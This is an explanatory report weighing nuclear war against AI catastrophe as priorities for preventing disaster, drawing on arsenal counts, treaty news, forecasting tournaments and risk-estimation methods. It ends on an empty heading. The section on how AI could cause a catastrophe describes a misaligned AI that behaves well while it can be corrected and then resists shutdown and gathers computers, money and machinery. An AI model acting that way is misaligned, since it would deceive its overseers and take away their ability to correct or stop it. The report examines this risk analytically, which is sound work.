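# Nuclear war and AI risk as competing priorities in preventing catastrophe

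## What exactly is being compared?

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence could each kill a large part of humanity or cut its history short within this century. Governments and protest movements have argued about nuclear weapons since 1945. Until the 2010s, it was mostly a small group of philosophers and computer scientists who worried about AI systems more capable than their makers. The charities, foundations and researchers who try to prevent global disasters have limited money and few trained people, so they must decide how much goes to each danger. Many of those who make the most explicit comparisons put AI first by a wide margin. They usually accept that nuclear war is the better-established danger but argue that it is much less likely to cause human extinction.

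Whether that argument works depends a good deal on what one counts.

### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe, extinction

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasting studies often set the threshold at 10 per cent of people within a few years, or more than 800 million deaths today. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

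These categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A war that killed three billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An AI system that took permanent control of the world's affairs could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone stayed alive and fed.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the two dangers, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about where the money should go. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with a large social impact, puts the chance that a nuclear war kills over 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 at about 1 in 10. It puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000. These guesses imply that humanity would come through roughly 999 in every 1,000 such wars with its long-run prospects intact. Suppose, with AI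 numbers invented for the example, that someone accepts both figures and gives AI a 3 per cent chance of killing over 10 per cent of humanity and a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Nuclear war is then over three times as likely as AI to kill that many people, but AI is 200 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

### How a nuclear war could start

Nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence, in which each refrains from attacking because it expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh anything it could gain. The threat of retaliation is credible only if a state could still carry it out after being attacked first, which strategists call second-strike capability. States protect this capability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them around on trucks, and keeping some ready to launch before incoming warheads land. This readiness guards against surprise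 attack, but it may leave a leader only minutes to decide whether an apparent attack is real.

A deliberate first strike becomes tempting when the other side's second-strike capability looks weak. According to 80,000 Hours, this could happen if missile defences became good enough to blunt retaliation, or if one state could destroy another's weapons before launch. The spread of missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads increases the temptation. One such missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos and is a valuable target in its own silo, so in a crisis each side gains by firing first.

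Nuclear war can also start through escalation, without anyone planning it, if a conventional war goes badly and a government comes to believe that holding back would be worse than launching. Some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a defender who sees one coming cannot tell which it carries. The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a mild example of the risk of escalation. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

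False alarms are another danger. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and declined to report an attack. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a rocket launched to study the aurora for an American Trident missile. Russia had received notice of the launch, but the notice never reached the operators, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate. Some may see these episodes as near misses and others as evidence that human checks work, but they at least show that errors can reach the people who must decide how to respond.

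In a large nuclear war, blast and radiation might cause only a minority of the deaths. Much of the fear concerns nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities could cause. Scientists disagree about how severe it would be.

### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes one of the standard public counts of nuclear weapons. It estimated that nine states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (SIPRI, 2026). The military stockpile in the table excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

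| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total with retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | none or negligible | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none or negligible | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | none or negligible | 60 | 60 |
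| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert. All these figures are estimates because most governments publish little or nothing about their arsenals.

The world total of nuclear warheads is far below its 1986 peak of roughly 70,300, and most of the fall came in the 1990s, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The total is still edging down, though only because Russia and the United States keep dismantling weapons they had already retired. But the usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads over 2025, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), and *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026) reports that this was the ninth yearly rise in a row. China is expanding fastest. *Increasing focus on nuclear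 weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has in its stockpile now.

No treaty now limits the size of nuclear arsenals. The last one that did was New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). Russia stopped taking part in data exchanges in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing the limits informally for a year. The United States never formally answered (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026), and President Donald Trump called instead for a new and better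 treaty. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. American officials want to include China in a new treaty, but China declined to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

Diplomacy since then has produced little that is binding. In May, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported talks about letting each country visit the other's nuclear sites. On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control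 talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls the declaration useful but woefully insufficient. It notes that the same three governments, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

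The best-known public gauge of the danger is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January, with New START about to lapse, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) set the clock closer to midnight than ever before. However, the setting doesn't help rank nuclear war against AI, because it is a panel's judgement rather than a probability and combines nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI into one number.

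### How AI could cause a catastrophe

In this report, an *AI catastrophe* means mass death or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI, whether the system acts against human intentions or people misuse it. No AI system has yet caused a disaster close to this scale, so the case for worry rests more on how one could happen than on past events.

Loss of control is the route to catastrophe that receives the most attention. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding the outputs they like and adjusting the system until it produces more of them, rather than writing out its aims line by line. A system can learn to earn the reward without acquiring the aim its developers intended, which researchers call misalignment. This is a nuisance in a weak system but would be more dangerous in one that could out-plan its overseers, because almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches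 the system off and it controls more computers, money and machinery. Such a system might behave well while people could still correct it and resist once they could not.

Sceptics of this argument doubt that trained systems will have stable, far-reaching aims, that intelligence converts so easily into physical power, or that developers would miss every warning sign. Many prominent AI researchers think the outcome is very unlikely. But in 2023, hundreds of other researchers and executives took it seriously enough to sign a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

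People could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI does what they ask. The usual example is engineered disease. Making a pandemic pathogen has so far taken rare expertise, but a system that could coach a novice, or design something worse than nature has produced, would give many more people that ability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts AI-aided design of pathogens to which humans have no effective defences among its concerns. Governments could misuse AI too. A ruler whose police, soldiers and officials were all machines would no longer need the population's cooperation and might never lose power.

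The remaining route is conflict over AI itself. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage has reason to hurry, to skimp on safety testing, and perhaps to sabotage or attack a rival before the rival's lead becomes too large to overcome. The United States, Russia and China are already building AI into their defence sectors. A war that began this way between nuclear powers could easily become nuclear, so some of the danger counts as both AI risk and nuclear risk.

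### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Probabilities alone do not settle where to spend the next dollar. For that, people in this debate mostly use a framework of three factors, which multiply together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per dollar spent on it. A danger a hundred times worse than another can therefore be the poorer investment if each dollar solves less than a hundredth as much of it, as a percentage. A problem that nobody can do anything about scores zero, however large it is.

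The neglectedness factor is easy to get wrong because it depends on which spending is counted. 80,000 Hours estimates philanthropic spending on nuclear security at around $30 million a year. It puts total spending at around $1 billion, after discounting government money for how little of it aims at preventing large wars. An extra million dollars adds over 3 per cent to the smaller sum and 0.1 per cent to the larger, so nuclear work looks more than thirty times as neglected on the first count as on the second. Choosing between the counts requires knowing which existing spending does the same job as the extra money.

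People who put AI first rely mainly on scale, which they measure in terms of existential catastrophe. They also argue that AI is the more neglected field. 80,000 Hours agrees, though less confidently than people usually argue from scale. Defenders of nuclear work also appeal to neglectedness, pointing to how little private money is left. They rely more than their opponents on tractability, because they can cite hotlines, treaties and the dismantling of tens of thousands of warheads. 80,000 Hours calls nuclear war "somewhat tractable" and warns that work on it carries a real risk of doing harm. Some defenders also dispute the argument from scale, either by measuring scale by the effect on people alive today or by treating nuclear war as an *existential risk factor*, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one.

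### Where the ranking came from

This way of reasoning owes much to effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 and tries to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. If the future could contain vastly more people than the present, an event that prevents that future is worse than one that kills billions but leaves survivors who can recover, so the existential measure is the natural one to use.

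The largest funder in this circle is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is another major funder of work on AI risk. Older foundations have funded nuclear security, including the Carnegie Corporation, Ploughshares and, until it left the field, the MacArthur Foundation.

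Many people's ranking of the two risks comes from figures in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start effective altruism. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with humanity's. These were considered personal judgements, not the output of a model, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the nuclear risk were three times his estimate and the AI risk a third of his estimate, AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Both estimates cover only existential catastrophe, so they don't show which of the two is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

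## How likely is a nuclear war, and how likely is an AI catastrophe?

Few people have estimated both dangers using the same definitions and deadlines. The main exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, and the institute gave prizes for well-reasoned explanations. Nobody can check forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so for those the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer.

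The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Group | Outcome by 2100 | From nuclear weapons | From AI | Larger danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 4% | 2.13% | Nuclear, 1.9 times |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.074% | 0.38% | AI, 5.1 times |
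| Specialists | Catastrophe | 8% | 12% | AI, 1.5 times |
| Specialists | Extinction | 0.55% | 3% | AI, 5.5 times |

Only the superforecasters' rows compare the same people's views of both dangers. The specialists' rows compare 13 nuclear experts with about 30 AI experts, and people may choose a field partly because they think its danger is large. The nuclear catastrophe figure shows little sign of this, since experts from other fields also gave a median of 8 per cent. But they put nuclear extinction at 0.19 per cent, lower than the nuclear experts did.

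Superforecasters and specialists each put the chances of a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe within a factor of two of each other, but they disagree about which is more likely. Both groups put the chance of extinction about five times higher for AI. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a crude estimate of how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. For the superforecasters, it is about 1 in 54 for nuclear catastrophes and 1 in 6 for AI catastrophes. For the specialists, it is about 1 in 15 and 1 in 4. This suggests that the usual argument for putting AI first depends mainly on the chance that the survivors of a catastrophe would also die out, and little on the chance of the catastrophe itself.

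The tournament forecasts also put AI risk above nuclear risk by much less than the hundredfold gap in Ord's figures. The superforecasters nearly agreed with him about nuclear weapons (0.074 per cent against his 0.1 per cent), so the gap is smaller almost entirely because they thought AI was less dangerous than he did. Some of that difference may come from definitions, because Ord counted permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

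The comparison also depends on the deadline. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5 per cent and of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, a ratio of fifty to one. In their forecasts for 2050, the ratio fell to 2.5 to one. They expected the nuclear risk to build up fairly evenly over time and most of the AI risk to come after 2030.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that both groups of participants would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. The institute also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar explains the difference by saying they thought AI deserved less money in total than nuclear risk but was more neglected.

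Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups had four months to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's views much. The groups disagreed most about AI over the long run.

### One detonation, a nuclear war, a nuclear catastrophe

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely, often because they refer to different events. These could include an accidental explosion that kills nobody outside a base, an exchange of a few weapons between two states, or a war that kills a tenth of humanity. A war that deadly would probably require hundreds of warheads aimed at cities, or a severe nuclear winter. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in one event by 2030, eight times the chance they gave to a nuclear catastrophe by that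 date.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on the steps between these events. It reports a survey of 110 specialists in nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, conducted between March and August 2024. The specialists had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a far lower threshold than the tournament's 10 per cent of humanity.

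The median expert gave 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. A sample of 401 members of the American public gave 10 per cent. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1 to 18.5 per cent. They thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across that war and conflicts involving China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

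Williams and colleagues also asked about single non-test detonations before 2030. A *deliberate* detonation is an attack by a state that understands the situation correctly. An *inadvertent* one is a launch by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack, as could have happened in 1983. An *accidental* one occurs when safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without a leader's order.

| Detonation before 2030 | Chance, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Effect on experts' catastrophe forecast | Effect on superforecasters' catastrophe forecast |
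|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4 times higher | 6.7 times higher |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 times higher | 3 times higher |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% | No change | No change |

The typical expert puts the chance that nuclear weapons will kill 10 million people by 2045 at 5 per cent. If someone deliberately used a nuclear weapon this decade, that forecast would rise fourfold to 20 per cent, so the expert would still think such a death toll unlikely. The typical superforecaster's figure would be about 7 per cent. Roughly 15 per cent of participants would lower their forecast after an accidental explosion, because the shock might push governments to act. By these forecasts, treating the chance of a detonation as the chance of a catastrophe overstates the danger several times over.

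The experts also put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25 per cent and said an invasion would slightly more than double their forecast of the risk. The median expert expected the risk to halve if governments adopted a full set of six policies, including a secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states.

All of these answers predate the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and the end of New START. A Harvard talk in October 2025, announced in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, repeated the 5 and 1 per cent figures from the same survey, so it isn't an update.

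### Turning different deadlines into yearly rates

Other estimates are annual probabilities. The best known are from Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019). Rodriguez averaged evidence from history, expert surveys and superforecasters to estimate the chance at about 1.1 per cent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. Forecasters who estimated the danger during the war in Ukraine used the US-Russia figure as a starting point.

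The estimates behind these averages vary widely. For the US–Russia figure, Rodriguez used estimates of 0.9 per cent a year from a model based on past false alarms, 0.24 per cent from a survey of 50 security experts, and 0.01 per cent from 2018 superforecasts. Their plain average is 0.38 per cent, but it falls to about 0.13 per cent without the false-alarm model, whose own 90 per cent range was 0.02 to 7 per cent.

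The evidence behind the 1.1 per cent estimate also mixes different events. It includes one wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years, a forecast of an attack that kills at least one person, and a survey about wars that kill at least a million. A 2005 survey of security experts raises the average. Their median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, but no attack occurred. Rodriguez calls the results "deceptively precise".

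To compare a yearly rate with a forecast for 2045 or 2100, one has to assume that the danger is the same every year. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

chance over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and, going the other way from a total chance *P*,

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

For small probabilities, this gives almost the same result as multiplying or dividing by the number of years, but the gap grows for larger ones. At 1.1 per cent a year, multiplying by 78 years gives 86 per cent, but the correct total is 58 per cent. The table converts the nuclear estimates to a common basis, taking the 2024 study's period as about 20.5 years and the 2022 tournament's as 78.

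| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance | Chance over 78 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 58% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | US–Russia nuclear war | 0.38% | 26% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 18% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 4% |
| Tournament, nuclear experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.11% | 8% |
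| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.05% | 4% |

Most of the spread in these estimates reflects the size of the event, with larger disasters rated less likely, as they should be. But the 2024 superforecasters gave 10 million deaths about the same yearly chance as the 2022 superforecasters gave eighty times as many. The smaller disaster has to be at least as likely as the larger one, and is presumably much more likely. The two panels had different members and answered different questions, and the 2024 panel may have been less worried, but the mismatch is a reason not to read much into a factor of two or three between any of these figures.

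The same conversion is very inaccurate for AI. Spreading the superforecasters' 2.13 per cent evenly over 78 years gives a 0.22 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which is 22 times their own forecast for that date. They thought the danger depended on machines that did not yet exist. A yearly rate for AI catastrophe is therefore nearly meaningless without the years it refers to.

### AI researchers and company leaders

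The most cited estimate of AI risk comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

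This 5 per cent should be compared with the tournament's 3 per cent for extinction only with care, because the question had no deadline and also covered a permanent loss of power that leaves people alive. A deadline may not change much, though. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 per cent for extinction within 100 years from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The larger problem for ranking the two dangers is that there is no estimate of nuclear risk from the same people who gave the 5 per cent.

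Some of the people closest to the technology give higher numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Such statements are evidence that people inside the field worry too, and Amodei has a commercial reason to play the risk down. But the statements as quoted don't specify a time frame or a death toll, and the paper argues for halting the race to superintelligence, so its selection of quotations probably leans towards alarming ones.

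Estimates depend heavily on who gives them. Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from around 50 to 70 per cent.

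Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers' question to 241 AI models and got a median answer of 10 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers probably repeat the human estimates. It would be a mistake to count them as a further estimate.

### The 2026 forecasts

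The tournament's AI figures date from 2022, and a lot has happened in AI since. Even then, they depended heavily on how far AI would advance. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

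That assumption has since become much easier to accept. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050. The panel defines AGI more narrowly, covering only non-physical work.

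The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's newest risk estimates, from May and June. They use the tournament's threshold of 10 per cent of humanity dying within five years, but are given separately for different speeds of AI development up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

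| AI catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

As with nuclear weapons, the estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 AI experts, counted any financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic. On that definition, its respondents gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These figures are little help in estimating the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

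Combining the two scenarios into one number takes some guesswork. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, when the panel began in 2025, experts expected 23 per cent of panellists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and 28 per cent to choose the slow one. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute changed its wording. If we still use the shares as rough weights, and assume the risk in the middle scenario lies anywhere between the risks in the other two, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4 and 8 per cent. The 2022 tournament's estimate for nuclear catastrophe was roughly the same.

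The rapid column may be closer to the truth, because the experts seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the spring survey, they expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would be 80 per cent reliable at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed the evaluation group METR had measured a new model at 3.1 hours.

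The institute has published no new forecast for nuclear war, but the panel's answers limit how high one could be. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes 67 per cent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Nuclear war, pandemics and everything else account for the remaining third, so on this view AI is at least twice as likely as nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30 per cent, so nuclear war could be the larger danger, as the superforecasters thought in 2022. These categories may overlap, however, because some of the panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other route to catastrophe that a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. They could therefore have counted a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe.

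## Are the nuclear estimates more trustworthy than the AI estimates?

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so analysts can count quiet years, crises and false alarms. This record partly supports the argument for spending on preventing nuclear war rather than on AI, which is that nuclear probabilities rest on history while those for AI rest on speculation. But the record bears mainly on how often a nuclear war starts. It helps little in judging whether a war would wipe out humanity, and the case for putting AI first depends mostly on that question.

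### Eighty years without a nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose a trial has succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times, and that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely beforehand. Then

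chance that the next trial succeeds = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

If we treat 80 years without nuclear war as 80 successful trials, Laplace's rule gives an 81/82 chance that the next year will also pass without one. That is an annual risk of about 1.2 per cent, close to the 1.1 per cent that Rodriguez estimated for Rethink Priorities. The same assumptions give a 49 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next 78 years. This is lower than the 62 per cent that a constant annual risk of 1.2 per cent would give, because under Laplace's rule each further year without nuclear war lowers the estimated risk.

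Much of that 1.2 per cent comes from the starting assumption, which puts the average yearly risk at 50 per cent before considering the record. We can learn less from the record alone. If the true risk were 5 per cent a year, the chance of 80 quiet years would be only 1.7 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. The chance is 45 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and 92 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so the quiet years favour the lower of those two rates by only about two to one.

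The rule also gives the same answer for any event that hasn't happened in those 80 years. It absurdly gives a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills everybody the same yearly chance of 1.2 per cent.

Laplace's rule of succession also fails when conditions change. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an example in which the rule assigns a child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts that Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, but added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise would be far more confident that it will rise again. People know a good deal about what makes nuclear war more or less likely, and much of that has changed since 1945, including the number of nuclear states and the treaties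 between them.

### Fault trees and near misses

Engineers who need the failure rate of something that has never failed often use a fault tree. They start from the failure, work back through the combinations of events that could produce it, and estimate each event separately. In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler built a fault tree for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They estimated how often the two countries are in a crisis, how often their warning systems give false alarms, and how likely leaders are to launch in response. Rodriguez used this false-alarm model, and the top of its range is 350 times the bottom.

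The range is wide because some branches of the tree have data and others don't. There are records of false alarms, but no leader has ever launched because of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm reaches a leader once a decade. The risk is 1 per cent a year if leaders would launch in one such case in ten, and 0.01 per cent if they would launch in one in a thousand. Eight alarms without a launch would be unsurprising at either rate.

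A tree can also leave out whole routes to war. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) notes that a reliable analysis needs a list of pathways that is, in principle, complete. Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett came closer to such a list in 2018 with a model of 14 interrelated scenarios. They also collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but did not calculate a total probability.

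Counting those 60 incidents barely changes the estimated annual risk of nuclear war. None of them led to war, so Laplace's rule, applied to incidents rather than years, gives a 1 in 62 chance that the next one will. There were 0.82 incidents a year over the 73 years to 2018, so the annual risk is 0.82 divided by 62, or 1.3 per cent. Applying the rule to the 73 years without nuclear war also gives 1.3 per cent. A longer list would mean that incidents happen more often but that each is less likely to lead to war, and the two effects almost cancel.

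Near misses help in estimating the risk of nuclear war only if we can judge how close they came to causing one. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that without Petrov and the Soviet naval officer Vasilii Arkhipov, there might already have been a global nuclear war. Arkhipov is said to have opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning. Two people could agree on every known fact about the night of Petrov's alarm and still disagree about whether the chance of war was 30 per cent or 1 per cent.

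### What the National Academies concluded

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study requested by the US Congress, found a "fundamental lack of direct evidence". It sorted the ways a nuclear war could start into seven overlapping classes, from a deliberate preventive attack to an unauthorised launch, and warned that the list was not exhaustive. The chance of each depends on what adversaries believe about one another and how they adapt, which is hard for outsiders to learn. For some parts of the risk, expert opinion is often the only information available.

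The National Academies committee did no risk analysis of its own and could not tell whether the overall risk was rising or falling. It doubted that a single overall figure would help policymakers much. It was more hopeful about narrower questions, such as which of several options reduces a risk most, and thought relative risks might be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones.

Expert opinion on nuclear war is also less settled than its long history might suggest. In October 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 per cent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within 12 months. Six weeks later, forecasters at Good Judgment gave 5 per cent, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Some past experts were far more certain and turned out to be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026),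 the political scientist John Mueller recalls that Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international politics, wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war.

### Would survivors see too clean a record?

This evidence may understate the danger, because only survivors could collect it. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be here to study it. The survivors of a very dangerous period could therefore see the same clean record as the survivors of a safe one.

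How much it does so depends on how many people a war would leave. Let *q* be the chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war, and let *s* be the number of people alive to look back after a war, as a share of the number there would have been without one. If the person looking back is equally likely to be any of the people in any of these possible histories, then

chance of seeing a clean record = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*)

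| True yearly risk | War leaves everyone | War leaves half | War leaves a tenth | War leaves nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 62% | 89% | 100% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 14% | 100% |

If a nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone looking back will see a record without one, however high the risk was, so the record is no evidence about the risk. If half of people would survive, the record is still strong evidence against a 5 per cent yearly risk. For a war at the tournament's threshold, which nine in ten people survive, the correction raises the bottom figure only from 1.7 to 1.8 per cent. This correction weights histories by their populations, which is disputed. On a rival view, it matters only whether anyone is left to look back, so a war with survivors needs no correction.

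The problem is therefore minor for estimates of most nuclear wars but severe for estimates of extinction. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 sets an upper limit on how often such wars happen, but not on how often they kill everyone. The superforecasters' estimate for nuclear extinction depends instead on judgements about soot, harvests and how survivors would cope.

### Chains of argument about AI

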